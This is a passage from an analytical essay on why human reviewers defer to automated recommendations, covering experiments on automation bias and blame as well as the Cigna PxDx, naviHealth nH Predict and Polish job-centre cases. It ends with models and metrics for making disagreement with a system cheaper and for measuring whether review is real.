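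| Experiment | Could someone show that the machine was wrong? | Did everyone answer privately first? | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Rarely, since it depended on future behaviour | No | Followed the AI more, right or wrong |
| Skitka and colleagues | Yes, from the gauges | No | Made as many errors |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes, by solving the puzzle | Yes | Were misled less often |

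Two features of the puzzle study may explain the difference. A student who has solved a puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. Every student also had to record an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so each group already had four opinions to compare, but in the COMPAS experiment a bot opened every chat with the machine's prediction.

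Neither feature seems to be enough by itself. The flight students could have proved the aid wrong by reading the gauges, but nothing forced them to look. The students who worked alone with the chatbot also answered first, as did half of the physicians in the heart-sound trial, and answering first didn't help those physicians. The three experiments are too different to support a firm conclusion, but one possibility is that people need to do their own work first and then hear from someone who can show them what they overlooked.

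 A researcher could test this by giving groups the same cases and varying only whether members record an answer beforehand.

The studies also measured reliance differently. Natali and colleagues counted people who gave up a right answer, while Chiang and colleagues counted everyone who ended up agreeing with a wrong one. In the puzzle study, groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer were misled less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice and scored slightly lower overall.

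Tully's claim resembles the puzzles more than the COMPAS cases, because a colleague who had read the letter could have shown it to the others and probably settled the disagreement. The reviewers at her agency never had that discussion, because they see one another's answers but not the reasons for them.

### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people put more of the blame for a mistake on the human when a machine shared the decision. We might expect the reverse if people relax because a machine shares the decision. In four studies, about 1,800 participants imagined a two-member team that processed bank loans, in which a person worked with either an AI system or a colleague. They then learned that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but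 not which member had caused it.

Participants who imagined themselves in the team rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when their partner was an AI. In one study, the average rose from 48 to 59. People who judged someone else's team also rated the human's responsibility higher, by 9 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility. They think it arises because people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human looks like the one who could have acted differently. This perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it.

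The studies were not preregistered, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame for an imaginary loan. In the COMPAS experiment, where people had made real choices, those in groups gave the AI more credit for correct decisions than individuals did. When the decision was wrong, working in a group made no significant difference to how much responsibility people assigned to the AI or themselves.

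In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked 633 Americans to judge real choices and measured how many points they would spend to punish the decision-makers. Each decision-maker had either kept 100 points or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity, in some cases after reading advice from GPT-4 or a person. A judge could spend up to 20 points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

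Judges used an average of 5.4 points to punish selfish people who had received no advice, 4.3 for those who had followed selfish advice and 6.1 for those who had ignored advice to be generous. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although they held people who followed an AI very slightly more responsible. The judges were punishing selfishness rather than honest mistakes, so the amounts may not apply in a benefits office.

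*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) also found that AI input reduced the responsibility people assigned to a biased decision-maker, by about as much as a human adviser's input did. This is compatible with the bank studies, because an AI adviser can take some of the blame off a person who would otherwise have no adviser, while an AI partner takes off less than a colleague who shares the work.

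All these judgements came after the decision, but Tully needed her worker to feel responsible beforehand, while he could still open the attachment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* takes this distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who separated legal and moral responsibility from the sense of responsibility that makes people think ahead about consequences. The article describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but the more they trusted it, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over.

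Skitka found a similar pattern in her first flight experiment. Students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). They said this afterwards, so some may have been explaining their errors, and the correlations can't establish causation.

A worker can therefore feel too little responsibility when he clicks "agree" and get too much of the blame once the harm comes to light. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which fitted the Detroit detective, describes this excess blame. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame in the same way.

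Tully's worker could easily end up in this position. He didn't set the threshold, leave photographs out of the calculation or decide how many claims he handled a day, but the record shows his click. The term shouldn't excuse him entirely, though. He could have read the letter by switching tabs, and someone with little control over a system may still deserve some of the blame for how he used it.

### What reviewers have to answer for

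Telling reviewers in advance that they will have to answer for their decisions can help. In another student experiment with automated flight aids, participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

Accountability worked less well with professionals. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been present also took part in a test of accountability, and making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experimenter's instructions may also have added little because pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives in their ordinary work.

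What people are accountable for also matters. The students were accountable for accuracy. If an agency's managers ask a worker only why he closed so few claims, he will feel accountable for speed, which gives him a reason not to open attachments.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. For a cheap test, this review could cost more than paying the bill. A team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna to find savings, therefore listed certain tests and the diagnoses that justified them. Software compared each claim with the list, which Cigna called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Claims that didn't match went to the company's medical directors for rejection.

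Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these rejections in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim.

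People at every stage had someone else to rely on. The directors signed what the software had selected. A former official who helped to conceive the programme said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department told them it was acceptable. Patients could appeal a wrong rejection, although Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. The directors' monthly scorecards showed how many PxDx cases they had handled but not whether their decisions were right.

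Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. His doctor had ordered the test because of bone pain, and it found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor's review added little, upholding the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor reviewed the records and found the test justified.

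Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, not AI or an algorithm, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it reviewed claims after treatment and that most patients faced no extra cost if it rejected them. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims in PxDx, and that medical directors reviewed those with mismatched codes and had no incentive to refuse them. Doctors could also resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

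Some of this reply is fair. Matching codes against a list is hardly AI, and for a chemical peel the diagnosis code may be enough to decide the claim. But the 94 per cent are claims that no doctor needed to see, so the figure isn't evidence of what the directors did with the rest. Cigna says the directors reviewed those remaining claims, but Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse did.

Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for oversight. Someone has to read the file unless the codes alone are enough to decide a claim, in which case the doctor's signature adds nothing and Cigna could have argued openly for a binding rule.

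Cigna members sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue, but found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna's evidence was that every PxDx rejection produces its own letter, and these three plaintiffs had none. Another plaintiff received such a letter, but says he didn't know Cigna was using PxDx until he read about it in ProPublica. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

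In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. By August 2026, it had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They propose to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and a related case is under way in Connecticut. The 2025 ruling addressed only whether the claims were plausible, as Courthouse News explained, so it did not settle whether the batch sign-off was lawful.

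### Putting one name on a decision

An organisation could try to prevent diffusion of responsibility by naming one owner for each decision, who must answer for it no matter who else was involved. The owner could then no longer assume that somebody else had checked the recommendation.

One Cigna medical director signed the letter refusing van Terheyden's claim, and another signed the rejection of his appeal. According to ProPublica, the first signature didn't lead anyone to read his file, but it gave the public someone to blame. ProPublica named three directors and reported how many claims each had rejected, although a director is unlikely to decide alone how many claims arrive in a month. The bank studies suggest that people already tend to blame the human who works with an AI, and a signature lets them identify that person.

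Comparing a person's caseload with the time available can help distinguish an owner of decisions from a scapegoat. The head of claims at Tully's agency signs 240 letters in a batch. Spending five minutes on each file would take him 20 hours, so he can't meaningfully own those decisions. A front-line worker who handles 30 claims in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, so he could reasonably answer for whether he read Tully's evidence and weighed it properly.

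He could not reasonably answer for the 70 per cent threshold or for a system that ignores photographs. The managers who made those choices should answer for them, and the head of claims should answer for whether staff have enough time. Responsibility is most likely to be diffused when people share a task and each can assume that another has done it. This arrangement again involves several people, who might blame one another after a mistake, but a worker who has to read the evidence can't assume that the manager who set the threshold has read it for him.

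The supervisor is a harder case because her task largely repeats the worker's. She could apply the stricter form of the four-eyes principle to a sample of claims, deciding each one before seeing his answer or the system's. When she and the worker disagree, they should look for a fact that one of them missed, rather than use the system's recommendation to break the tie, as some of the COMPAS groups did. If they still can't agree, the agency could apply a rule chosen in advance, such as paying the claimant.

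There is little direct evidence that naming an owner improves decisions. The experiments on accountability come closest, but the students in the flight simulations had accurate gauges, and their only job was to perform the task well. It is uncertain whether accountability would also help benefits staff who have a long queue and a screen that leaves out some of the evidence.

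## What it costs an employee to disagree with the system

A worker who has to answer for a decision may still sign one he disagrees with, because signing is safest for him. Paying Joan Tully would have meant extra paperwork for the front-line worker and drawn his supervisor's attention. Refusing her took one click, and nobody was likely to ask him about it afterwards. On this view, incentives like these matter more than skill or attention, and training will change little until the organisation changes what happens to people who disagree.

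### When an override is worth it

McLaughlin and Spiess, who model a recommendation as a default, suggest two reasons why a reviewer might hesitate to depart from it. An institution may audit people who depart from its recommendations. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so a bad result may hurt more if they departed from the default. In both cases, the recommendation changes the reviewer's preferences as well as his beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent and show that they make reviewers respond too strongly to recommendations.

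A simplified version shows how large the effect could be. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong, *a* the blame he expects for following a wrong recommendation, *b* the blame for overriding a right one, and *k* the fixed cost of any override, such as the paperwork. (Here *a* and *b* measure what happens to the reviewer, not the harm to the claimant.) If he agrees, his expected cost is *pa*. If he overrides, it is (1 − *p*)*b* + *k*. Overriding is better for him only if

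*p* > (*b* + *k*)/(*a* + *b*).

| Blame for wrongly following (*a*) | Blame for wrongly overriding (*b*) | Fixed cost (*k*) | How sure he must be before he overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | He never overrides |

Suppose the worker has read the doctor's letter and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that "Refuse" is wrong. He pays Tully in the first two rows and refuses her in the other three. In the last row he would refuse her even if he were certain that "Refuse" was wrong, because what he is certain to lose by disagreeing, *k*, is greater than the most he can lose by agreeing, *a*.

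By the same arithmetic, he has a reason not to read the letter. Opening an attachment takes time and benefits him only if something in it might change what he does, and in the last row nothing could. A manager who saw that he never opened attachments might diagnose automation bias and send him on a course, when he had learned that looking was pointless.

The numbers are invented, and blame isn't the only thing people care about. A worker who would lie awake over refusing a woman with epilepsy has a higher *a* than the one his employer gave him. We could explain almost any decision by choosing suitable values for *a*, *b* and *k*, so we need to test the model with evidence from workplaces where someone changed the costs, or where staff disagreed with a system and approved its recommendation anyway.

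### Targets at naviHealth

The American company naviHealth seems to have been such a workplace. It managed rehabilitation for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles.

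An algorithm called nH Predict compared each patient with six million others in a database and estimated how many days the patient would need in a nursing home. Case managers, who had clinical training, gathered the records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more days or recommend an end to payment. A physician employed as a reviewer made the final decision.

The company's targets turned the algorithm's estimate from a prediction into something close to a recommendation. According to documents that STAT obtained, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 the company narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to each case manager's total, so if the algorithm projected 100 days for ten patients combined, the 2023 target allowed them about 101.

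A margin of 3 per cent or 1 per cent leaves a case manager very little room to disagree with the algorithm. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder and heart failure, for whom the algorithm estimated 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days. A 3 per cent margin would allow about 14 extra days for the whole group, and a 1 per cent margin fewer than five. An association of nursing homes told Senate investigators about a patient for whom the algorithm predicted 13.2 days, although the patient had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Covering those 16 days would take more than three times the 1 per cent allowance.

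Patients who left early could make up the difference. The 2023 document specified that the total included short stays, such as those of patients who soon had to return to hospital, so a patient's relapse could help a case manager meet the target.

Former employees also told STAT that managers resisted attempts to extend care and questioned whether employees who kept trying needed retraining. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40 in one week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A training document suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers should say that the prediction already reflected similar patients. It included the question "Why would this patient be any different?" This is the right question, because an override needs a fact that the algorithm lacks. The company said the document was meant to draw out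 such evidence, but case managers thought it glossed over differences between patients.

Employees who did press for more days often failed to get them. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that physician reviewers had ended payment for patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers interviewed for the November article said most of their requests for extensions failed. This makes the incentive worse than the formula suggests, because an employee faces the full consequences of objecting each time but only occasionally changes the result.

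Staff who agreed with the system, by contrast, faced few consequences. They didn't always learn what happened to patients afterwards. Supervisors tracked appeals, which might have made staff more careful about ending payment too soon. But Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said that when her patients appealed too often, her supervisor asked whether she had found out why. She took this to mean that she should have explained more to the patients.

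The company dismissed Lynch in the spring of 2023. She told STAT it did so because she had missed performance goals, including the one on length of stay, and deadlines for filing documents. She attributed the late filing to her caseload, and the company had given her a performance plan and chances to improve. Her dismissal shows that her job depended partly on meeting the length-of-stay target. It is weaker evidence that employees lose their jobs for disagreeing with the algorithm, because a company with no algorithm may also dismiss an employee who files late.

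These accounts don't show how often the algorithm was wrong. Lynch described a man of 78 who couldn't yet climb his stairs after knee surgery, but even to her, Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. Another former case manager approved of the algorithm because most patients want to go home and are less likely to catch infections there. Several said the algorithm was useful and the problem was how managers applied it.

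UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees an incentive to do so, and that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. The spokesperson also said that supervisors didn't apply the target to individual patients. But a target for total days affects every patient included in it, because each extra day for one patient leaves fewer for the rest.

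UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in court. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, its term for case managers, may approve care but not deny it, and a licensed physician reviews any case that could end in a denial. The company then had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 such physicians, each with eight to twelve weeks of training. This is a safeguard, at least on paper, because no therapist with a target to meet can end payment alone. But if coordinators can approve care, they also decide which cases a physician sees. Pressure to approve fewer days would send more cases to the physicians, even if every physician judged each one honestly.

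### What the Lokken lawsuit has established

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny care.

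The lawsuit is also the source of the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90 per cent error rate. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 per cent of the appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But if the 0.2 per cent figure is right, a wrong denial almost never came back to the person who had recommended it, which makes *a* very low in the model.

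In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The central question now is whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions.

The employees' incentives became part of the evidence a year later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company had objected that its employees' disciplinary records were irrelevant, and the court agreed not to require records for the whole workforce. The court expressly did not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage.

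The order also cites a Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The targets that STAT found date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't have caused the increase. A stricter reading of Medicare's rules or earlier pressure on staff could have caused it.

On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The argument that day had little to do with oversight. The families say that customers overpaid for their insurance, and the company wanted to add a defence based on the rates it had filed with regulators. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) called that defence untimely.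 On 4 September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the central allegations and any liability, and noted that the court had not certified a class.

No court has found that naviHealth's staff signed denials they thought were wrong. Even a victory for the families might not settle whether they did, because a jury could decide that an algorithm had replaced the promised doctors without deciding why anyone went along with it. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth in 2024 and now calls it Home & Community Care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

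### Polish counsellors who could say no

Poland's public job centres used software that assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles based on 24 questions. The third profile, which covered about 30 per cent of them, gave access to almost no help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics showed counsellors changing the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider each decision, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned it.

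Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, give the more exact figure of 0.58 per cent and describe what an override involved. A counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. A justification that took three minutes to type would have lengthened the interview by more than half.

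An employee who agreed with a wrong profile risked almost nothing, because the unemployed had no procedure for appealing it and some didn't know they had a profile. In the model's terms, *k* was high and *a* was close to zero, so we should expect almost no overrides.

The counsellors probably didn't stay silent because they trusted the software. AlgorithmWatch notes that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices rather than of the individual counsellors who clicked "accept", but they are hard to reconcile with blind trust. Almost half of counsellors had also changed a profile at least once, so those counsellors knew how.

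Some of the counsellors' disagreement didn't appear in the statistics. The software recorded a changed profile as an override, but it had no way to detect answers that a counsellor had chosen to produce a particular profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors had a lot of freedom in how they asked questions and recorded replies. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person who lacked only a registered address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also sometimes adjusted results to suit the unemployed person.

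When an organisation makes it hard for employees to disagree openly, they may disagree in ways that nobody can review. A counsellor who entered a false answer left no explanation for a supervisor to check, and the false answer could help or harm the person concerned. The override rate therefore understates how much discretion counsellors used.

The Polish evidence can't separate the effect of fear from that of lack of time, because the written justification involved both. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. It also argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances, which supports the incentives view. The government decided to abolish the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that its legal basis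 was inadequate, so nobody found out whether counsellors would have behaved differently with less paperwork.

Staff elsewhere have disagreed with algorithms quite freely. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. They thought the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and knew too little about the context, but they didn't object to such tools in principle. Those workers received a score, which doesn't itself recommend an action for them to reject. The contrast with Poland suggests that people don't automatically defer to an algorithm's score, though the two jobs differ in many other ways.

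### Reputational cover for judges

Albright's study of bail in Kentucky comes closest to isolating the effect of a recommendation. Judges there already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for some defendants but not others. The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant, so any change in their decisions must have had another cause. In April 2025, Albright estimated that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

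She argues that the recommendations gave judges reputational cover, meaning protection from blame for decisions that followed a recommendation. Releasing someone who then commits a violent crime is a highly visible mistake. A judge who had followed the recommendation could point to the state's policy instead of having to defend her own judgement. In the model, the recommendation reduces *a*.

Protection from blame is only one possible reason for the change. Judges may have read the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to accept a ready answer. Incentives may still have played some role, but a judge who defers to the legislature isn't necessarily protecting herself.

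The Kentucky result also suggests that protection from blame can improve decisions, depending on which mistakes people feared before they had it. Judges have reason to detain too many people, because only their lenient mistakes become public. A lenient recommendation can offset that pressure and let a judge release someone she already thought was safe. The naviHealth targets instead made it safer for an employee to end care that she thought a patient needed.

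Elections could offer another way to test whether judges follow the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, since elections change how much a judge has to lose but not her skill. If judges do want that protection, detention should rise before an election mainly among defendants the algorithm recommends detaining, because releasing them would be hardest to explain. A similar rise among defendants the algorithm recommends releasing would suggest only that judges become harsher when they face voters.

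Judges don't always follow a recommendation, even when doing so would protect them from blame. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, which often made their decisions less accurate. Judges have no supervisor with a monthly adherence target, and deciding for themselves is a large part of their job. Polish counsellors had much less standing to override recommendations.

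### How managers and jurors judge people who disagree

Disagreeing may hurt an employee's standing with managers even where no rule penalises it. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Ethan Burris (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it. Managers also tended to see the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

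Burris wasn't studying AI, and changing the outcome of one claim is a smaller challenge than proposing a new policy. A manager might not even notice it. But someone who overrides the same system every day is implicitly telling the people who bought it that it doesn't work well, and a dashboard that counts overrides makes this hard for them to miss. The finding also suggests why a promise of no formal discipline might not reassure staff, since a manager can keep that promise and still rate someone lower for being difficult.

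Clinicians who disagree with an AI have to think about juries as well as managers. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

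This comes close to measuring *a* and *b* directly. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed has wrongly followed it, and one who dismisses a correct warning has wrongly overridden it. Jurors blamed radiologists more for wrongly overriding, so a radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit should agree with the AI in some cases where she thinks it is probably wrong. Part of the difference in blame is reasonable, because a warning gives her a reason to look again.

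The experiment covers only missed disease, so we can't infer from it how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through surgery. The participants also read a short description and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. A hospital worker's fear of a lawsuit may have little to do with the actual risk of one.

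### Making disagreement cheaper

If incentives are the problem, the remedies are mostly administrative. The model gives a rough estimate of how much each remedy could help the reviewer who has to be 86 per cent sure before overriding the system.

| Remedy | Change in the model | How sure he must then be |
|---|---|---|
| Equal paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing | *k* falls from 0.2 to 0 | 71% |
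| Protection for people who override | *b* falls from 1 to 0.4 | 75% |
| Both together | Both changes | 50% |
| Equal blame for wrongly agreeing | *a* rises from 0.4 to 1 | 60% |

With these numbers, neither equal paperwork nor protection is enough by itself. If an agency simplified its override form but a supervisor disapproved of every changed decision, a reviewer would still sign refusals that he thinks are probably wrong.

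Tully's agency could equalise the paperwork for agreeing and overriding by asking for a written reason when workers agree. This would make them think about the case, but two extra minutes on each of thirty claims would take an hour out of a worker's day, and workers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. A better option would be to shorten the override form to one line naming the evidence the system missed, and to drop the automatic referral to the supervisor. Some extra scrutiny of overrides is justified if many of them are wrong, but the agency could provide it by checking a random sample of all decisions.

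Protection is harder to design, because the implicit consequences the EDPS warns about are hard to forbid. The agency could hide individual override counts from the managers who write appraisals and judge workers on whether a sample of their decisions was correct, whether they accepted or overrode the recommendation. Protection can also go too far. If *b* fell to 0.1 and *k* to zero while *a* stayed at 0.4, the reviewer would override whenever he thought the chance of error was above 20 per cent, and most of those overrides could be wrong. The agency could avoid this by protecting any override that cites specific evidence, even if the override turns out to be wrong.

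Abolishing adherence targets is the least expensive change and seems the easiest to justify. Insurers have legitimate reasons to monitor how long patients stay, because nursing homes have sometimes kept people longer than necessary in order to bill for the extra days. But a target for agreement with an algorithm rewards staff for agreeing even when the algorithm is wrong. An insurer could instead measure how many of each employee's decisions an independent clinician would reverse, counting stays that were too long as well as too short.

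Rules about individual decisions won't necessarily remove such targets. Since January 2024, Medicare has required private insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, and regulators told STAT that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. A company could still tell its clinicians to assess every patient individually while rating them on the total number of days their patients stay.

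There is little evidence that these remedies work. The Kentucky study shows that changing a recommendation can change decisions, and probably that protection from blame matters, but the state wasn't trying to encourage dissent. Experiments that held people accountable for accuracy, and so gave them more reason to avoid wrongly agreeing, helped students but had no significant effect on professional pilots. Bernstein and colleagues found that information about the AI's error rates could help a radiologist's defence, which suggests that hospitals might make disagreeing less frightening by publishing those rates. This finding also comes from written scenarios.

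Neither naviHealth nor the Polish job centres tested equal paperwork or protected overrides. The closest either came was in November 2023, when naviHealth managers told front-line staff to use more of their own discretion. The company had previously barred them from approving rehabilitation for certain patients, such as most permanent residents of nursing homes, and required them to refer those requests to physicians. According to current and former employees, the physicians usually refused. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said of the earlier rules. The company said it made the change after an internal review found that front-line staff could handle more of these cases. Comparing approvals before and after would have helped show the effect of the change, but naviHealth told STAT that it didn't know its denial rates.

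McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm instead, so that it makes a recommendation only when it estimates with confidence that following the recommendation would improve on the person's unaided decision. They prove that a simple version of this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. The rule spares reviewers the consequences of disagreeing in doubtful cases, because they have no recommendation to disagree with. But the system must identify the doubtful cases itself, and one that couldn't read Tully's letter would probably have recommended "Refuse" anyway.

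### Separating fear from belief

Incentives can't explain all deference. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had no supervisor counting their overrides, and they still accepted about 42 per cent of the recommendations when every one was wrong. The people who predicted reoffending with COMPAS earned money for each correct answer, so agreeing with a wrong prediction lost them that payment. Both groups seem to have deferred because they thought the system was probably right.

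An observer in the workplace cannot tell the two causes apart. A benefits agency could separate them by randomly assigning workers to ordinary conditions or to a protected group with a one-line override form, no adherence target, and appraisals that ignore the number of overrides. Both groups would have the same system, training, caseload and mix of claims. Investigators would then decide a sample of the claims from scratch to find out which recommendations were wrong.

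A random half of the workers in each group would also tell outside researchers what they thought the right decision was, and their managers would never see the answers. Only half would be asked because the question itself might make people think harder.

Suppose that, out of every 100 wrong recommendations, workers under ordinary conditions privately recognize 25 as wrong but override only 10, while protected workers override 40. Protection would then prevent 30 of the 90 errors that ordinary workers let through. In 15 of those 30, the ordinary workers knew the recommendation was wrong and signed anyway. In the other 15, they didn't notice the error, presumably because noticing it was of no use to them. The remaining 60 would need another remedy, such as better information or a better system.

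If protected workers overrode no more wrong recommendations than the others, the incentives view would be mistaken about that agency. If they overrode many more of both the wrong and the right recommendations, fear would have been preventing bad overrides as well as good ones, and the agency would have to weigh the benefit of the additional good overrides against the harm of the bad ones. The trial should run long enough for workers to trust the protection, which may take at least one round of appraisals.

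An answer might come sooner from the documents in the Lokken case. If requests for extra days fell sharply when naviHealth's target narrowed from 3 to 1 per cent, while its algorithm, its patients and Medicare's rules stayed much the same, it would be hard to attribute the fall to a sudden increase in trust in the algorithm. The court has ordered the company to produce the evaluation records, but outside researchers could make the comparison only if both those records and the requests became public.

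## How to tell whether a review is substantive

An inspector who visits Joan Tully's agency can easily obtain the log of approvals and the rate at which staff override the system. The log would show that a worker approved Tully's refusal, whether or not he read her file. The override rate seems more useful but is still hard to interpret. A worker who never overrides the system can't be correcting its errors, but one who often does may be overriding the wrong cases, and a careful reviewer of a good system may rarely override it.

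### Two reviewers and a thousand recommendations

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 10 recommendations, all of which were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 100, of which 5 were wrong. A caught twice as many errors as B, but a manager who saw only their override rates, 1 per cent and 10 per cent, might think B was the better reviewer.

A better measure is discrimination, which is the override rate among wrong recommendations minus the override rate among right ones.

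| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 of 950 (0%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Discrimination | 0.20 | 0 |
| Errors after review | 40 | 140 |

B would have done as well by overriding every tenth claim without reading it. If each claim has only two possible outcomes, B corrects 5 errors and creates 95, so the agency would have made fewer mistakes without a reviewer. A helps somewhat but misses four out of five errors.

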